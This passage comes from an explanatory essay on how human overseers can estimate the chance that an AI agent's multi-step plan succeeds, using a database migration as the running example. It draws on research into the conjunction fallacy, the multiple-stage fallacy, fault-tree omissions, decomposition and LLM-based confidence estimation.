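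For each step, the overseer asks how likely it is to work if all the earlier steps have worked. Records of the agent's past jobs are a good starting point, as in reference-class forecasting. It can be easier to count cases: out of 100 weekends like this one, the agent might get past the first step on 95, the second on 86, and the remaining four on 81, 69, 62 and 59. Someone who counts this way is less likely to forget that each estimate assumes the earlier steps worked, because each count starts from only the weekends when they did.

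Fallbacks come next. Suppose the agent can recopy part of the data when it can't repair the mismatches at step 4, and this rescues 60% of the failures there. The probability for step 4 becomes

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.94,

and the chance that the whole plan works rises from 0.59 to 0.65. The true gain is probably smaller, since a second copy would leave less time for the tests at step 6.

Finally, the overseer allows for failures that aren't on the list, such as the supplier locking the company's account. If there is a 5% chance that something like this stops a migration that would otherwise have worked, the final figure is 0.65 × 0.95, or about 0.62.

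This is well below the first estimate of 0.80. The gap doesn't show which figure is wrong, but it is useful because the overseer has to find out. The story may have made the first estimate too high, or the overseer may have given a step too low a probability or forgotten a fallback.

### Evidence from the health survey

The closest early evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's survey question about heart attacks and men over 55. Small changes to the question made conjunction errors much rarer.

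| Form of the question | Students | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Counts out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Counts, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

In a different group, of advanced Stanford students who had taken a statistics course, 28% made the error with the original percentages. Rewording the question seems to have helped about as much as a course, though the comparison is rough because the students were different.

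Tversky and Kahneman were much less successful at preventing errors about Linda, even when they offered bets. They suggest that people easily see that one group of men contains another, but don't easily see that one description of a person covers another. A plan is a single case, like Linda, but imagining 100 weekends turns it into a group. This may be the best reason for using counts.

These results show that people became more consistent, not that their estimates became more accurate. A student who put heart attacks at 40% and the combination at 35% would have made no conjunction error, even if the true figures were 10% and 8%. The students also didn't carry out the full procedure. The extra question asked what proportion of all the men were over 55, not what proportion of the heart attack patients were, and nobody had to multiply anything. Tversky and Kahneman claim only that breaking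 a problem down and calculating gives "some protection" against such errors.

They also summarise earlier research in which people generally estimated the chance of two events both happening as higher than the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. An overseer who multiplies the step probabilities should therefore expect a lower figure than their initial estimate, but it will be an improvement only if the step probabilities are reasonably good.

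### Small errors at every step

Small changes in the step probabilities can change their product a lot. The table shows the effect of altering the original six estimates for the migration in different ways.

| Change to the estimates | Chance that every step works |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Every step 0.05 lower | 0.42 |
| Every step 0.05 higher | 0.81 |
| Every step 0.02 higher | 0.67 |
| Fallback rescues 60% of failures at step 4 | 0.65 |

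Few people can tell whether a step's chance of success is 0.90 or 0.95, yet errors of this size can decide whether a company with a threshold of 0.70 approves the plan. If the errors were unrelated, with each estimate as likely to be 0.05 too high as 0.05 too low, they would partly cancel and the product would typically be off by about 0.08. But one person usually makes all six estimates, and someone who is too optimistic about the backup is probably too optimistic about the tests. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) note in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. A later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that estimates built by multiplication are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

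The row for 0.02 matters most for causal narratives. Multiplying the step probabilities stops an overseer from confusing the strength of the links with the chance that the whole chain holds, but a persuasive account of the links could also raise each probability. If it adds 0.02 to every step, the product rises from 0.59 to 0.67, and the overseer has a calculation to support the higher figure. Estimating the steps from a plain list before reading the agent's account would be safer.

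Asking the agent for the probabilities would save effort, but their value depends on how well they match the agent's results. The same was true of the probabilities that students saw beside an AI's answers.

### Steps that share a cause

Records usually show how often a type of step works in general, and multiplying those rates can give the wrong probability for the whole plan when the steps' outcomes share a cause.

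Suppose an agent has to connect four applications to a new database, using the supplier's manual. There is a 0.8 chance that the manual is accurate, in which case all four connections will work. If it is inaccurate, each connection has a 0.5 chance of working, independently of the others. Each one therefore works 90% of the time overall, and an overseer who multiplies 0.90 by itself four times gets 0.66. The true chance is

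0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.81.

| Connection | How often it works in general | Chance that it works, given that the earlier ones did | Chance that all so far work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Each success is evidence that the manual is accurate, so it raises the chance that the next connection works. The general success rate stays at 0.90 and doesn't reflect this increase.

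Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove that step estimates can be perfectly calibrated and still give the wrong answer when multiplied. In their example, two steps each succeed half of the time, and a single coin toss decides both. Multiplying gives 1/4. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 1/2. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. For any two steps with overall success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them,

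P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation between any two of the four connections is 0.44, so the chance that both work is 0.85, rather than the 0.81 it would be if they were independent. Steps could be negatively correlated if they compete for time. For example, on weekends when the agent repairs every mismatch, it might have fewer hours left for testing.

When success at one step makes success at the next more likely, multiplying the steps' general success rates underestimates the chance that they all succeed. Lin and colleagues point out that this kind of dependence therefore can't explain a product that is far too high. An overseer whose products keep coming out above the real success rate should first suspect that the individual estimates are too optimistic. The product is also a poor estimate of the chance of reaching the goal when the agent can retry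 a failed step or change its plan, because the agent can then still reach the goal after a failure.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to the method is that it makes almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for US president, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1/64, or about 2%. Yudkowsky returned to this forecast the following spring, when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump won the nomination.

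A single result can't show that 2% was unreasonable in August, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence against Silver's method, because by then it was underestimating a candidate who kept succeeding. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to three mistakes.

The first error is using probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages succeeded. Even people who know they should assume this find it hard, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds much less than seeing him do it. Similarly, an overseer estimating step 5 on Thursday may not fully allow for how well the migration must be going if the agent has reached that step.

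The second mistake is overlooking other routes to the goal, which the procedure tries to correct with fallbacks.

The third is a reluctance to give probabilities close to 1. Suppose an agent describes the migration as 30 small steps, each with a 0.98 chance of success. The chance that all of them work is about 0.55. An overseer who thinks 0.98 sounds overconfident and writes 0.95 for each step will get 0.21. This is the reverse of the error in Bar-Hillel's gambles, where people overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen. Asking for a probability at each step may therefore replace an overestimate of a long plan's chances with an underestimate.

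The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more of them, and a critic of the migration could do this without finding anything wrong with the plan. One defence is to group the nearly certain steps and estimate them together. An overseer might be unwilling to give each of ten routine commands a 0.99 probability of working, but willing to give a 0.9 probability that all ten will work.

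Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that this kind of argument may be more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy. Someone who has learned to distrust detailed plans could therefore be too quick to accept a low probability obtained by multiplying the estimates for each step.

Yudkowsky's own worst example was programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of how such estimates had turned out before calling the method a fallacy. This seems fair, because Yudkowsky's post describes ways of doing the calculation badly, while calling it a fallacy implies that the calculation itself is a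 mistake. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used staged estimates all the time. This is only a recollection, but the project was a tournament that scored forecasts for accuracy.

Another commenter thought Kaufman had probably made the first mistake anyway. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did, something surprising must have happened, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at most of the later stages. It is very hard to adjust each of about 30 probabilities for everything the earlier steps imply, though it is more manageable with six.

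The same dispute surrounds Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI systems that seek power, which the forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* lists among the uses of this method. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities (0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.95) and got about 0.05 for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so he didn't make the first mistake in its simplest form. Critics can still argue that he allowed too little for what the earlier conditions imply, or for other routes to catastrophe. Adding 0.10 to each of the first five figures would also more than double the result, to 0.12. A company that runs dozens of migrations can check whether its multiplied estimates are usually too low, but there is no record of similar cases against which to check Carlsmith's.

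### Failures that nobody listed

Leaving causes of failure off the list pushes the estimate the other way. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to show how a system can fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. Students saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version with three of the main branches missing. All the students estimated how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

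If people allowed properly for the missing branches, they would move the failures on those branches to "all other problems". The researchers used the answers of people who saw the full tree to calculate how large that category should have been.

| Who judged | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
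| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet they gave the category only half of what it should have received. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A plan that mentions few risks might seem safer for the same reason.

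The experiment again compares the groups' judgments with each other, not with how often ignition faults actually stop cars, so the people who saw the full tree could have been less accurate. It does show that "other" is a weak reminder of what the list leaves out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and concluded that the main problem is availability, meaning that people give too little weight to causes that don't come to mind. Ambiguity about which category a cause belongs to explains some of the effect. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who know more about the subject are less biased but still don't adjust fully. An experienced database engineer should therefore be better than a manager at guessing how much the agent's list of risks has missed, but will probably still guess too low.

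The allowance for unlisted failures is therefore the number in the procedure that an overseer is most likely to underestimate. If the right allowance for the migration is 15% and the overseer uses 5%, the final figure is 0.62 when it should be 0.55. Past failures can help the overseer estimate the allowance. Suppose 22 of a company's last 40 migrations succeeded, and 5 of the 18 failures had causes that no plan had mentioned. If those 5 would otherwise have succeeded, unlisted causes stopped 5 of 27 migrations, or about 19%.

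An overseer can make both this mistake and the mistakes behind the multiple-stage fallacy when judging the same plan. The two kinds of mistake push the estimate in opposite directions, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Does breaking a question down improve accuracy?

MacGregor and Armstrong tested this with 280 people and ten questions that had known answers. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated its parts, which were then multiplied. The researchers expected the second method to help only when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it. The table gives the typical error for six of the questions. An error of 2 means the answer was twice or half the true value.

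| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

The results mostly fit the prediction. Estimating the parts gave better answers for five of the six very large quantities, sometimes much better, and worse answers for three of the four small ones. The method works only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors don't all go in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet the first condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

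The experiment tested estimates of quantities, not probabilities, so its results apply only loosely to plans. A migration's 0.59 chance of success, for example, can't be overestimated by a factor of 93, because a probability can't exceed 1. For a short plan of a familiar kind, the experiment gives little reason to expect an improvement, and some reason to fear harm if the steps are harder to judge than the whole. An overseer who has seen 40 migrations may have a good sense of how often they succeed without knowing how often step 4 does.

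Long plans may be different. If a plan has 50 steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is about 0.08, and people may find that as hard to judge as billions of bushels of wheat. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that very small probabilities could count as extreme values, but they didn't test any. Errors in the step estimates would also compound over 50 steps, so multiplying the estimates might show that the plan is fragile without giving a reliable figure.

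There is even less evidence on yes-or-no forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found surprisingly little research on whether decomposition improves accuracy. The successes the review describes mostly involved splitting a series of figures, such as monthly sales, into a trend and seasonal changes. The review warns that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra judgments tire people. The post calls the evidence that multiplying probabilities helps "quite weak". A commenter thought the evidence against it was equally weak, but the post's author replied that conceptual objections like Yudkowsky's are decent evidence against the method. The post estimates that four forecasters could run a small test, with 70 forecasts of 20 minutes each, in less than six hours.

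### Step probabilities from language models

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar procedure with AI judges. A language model read the full record of an agent's finished work and estimated the chance that the agent had succeeded. It first split the claim that the agent had accomplished its task into smaller claims that all had to be true. For a repaired program, these might be that the bug is gone and that the repair caused no new ones. The model then looked for evidence that supported each claim, undermined it or left it unverified, and gave each claim a probability in a separate step. Multiplying these probabilities gave the final estimate.

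On three sets of difficult tasks, estimating the probability of each claim separately and combining the figures gave better calibrated estimates than asking the model for one overall probability. It also led to better decisions about which results to accept, at a cost of 4 to 7 cents per estimate with the best-performing version. Listing the claims alone did not account for the improvement. If the same is true of people, an overseer who only reads a plan that the agent has divided into steps will get little of the benefit.

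King and colleagues also found that one rival method looked well calibrated but barely distinguished successes from failures. The agents succeeded on about 73% of the software tasks, so a judge that always answered 0.73 would be almost perfectly calibrated on average but useless for deciding which results to reject. A company testing step probabilities on its overseers would need to measure discrimination as well as calibration.

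A finished run is easier to judge than a plan because its record may show that a test passed or that the agent gave up on running it. An overseer judging a weekend plan on Thursday has no such record. King and colleagues also multiply the claims' probabilities, which treats the claims as independent once the judge has read the record. That assumption is more reasonable when the record has already revealed most of the causes the claims share, such as whether the manual was accurate.

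Results for agents' own estimates are less encouraging. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining early and late estimates also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes estimating success from the whole record of a run, whereas most earlier methods used only the agent's final action.

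*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) questions whether steps should have their own probabilities. Many different actions can lead to the same goal, so it is often unclear whether a particular step was "correct". The paper proposes that the agent instead estimate, at each step, the chance that the whole task will succeed. An overseer could do the same at checkpoints. For the migration, the chance that every step will work is 0.59 at the start and 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, once the agent has completed step 4. If the overseer's estimate at that point is only 0.60, something in the work so far has probably worried them, and they can still stop the agent before it connects the live applications.

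Approving a plan requires an estimate before the agent acts, and *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) aims to provide one. After each completed task, a language model labels each action as productive or not. When the agent proposes a new action, an AI critic retrieves similar past actions and uses them to estimate the chance that this one will advance the task. The estimates helped in choosing which actions to carry out. But the labels come from a model and can be wrong, so an action that only looked productive could make similar actions seem safer later.

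None of these studies had a person estimate the probability of each step in an AI's plan, multiply the probabilities and then decide whether to approve the plan. The AI judges assessed finished runs or single actions, and the people in the older experiments made estimates about quantities, car faults and heart attacks.
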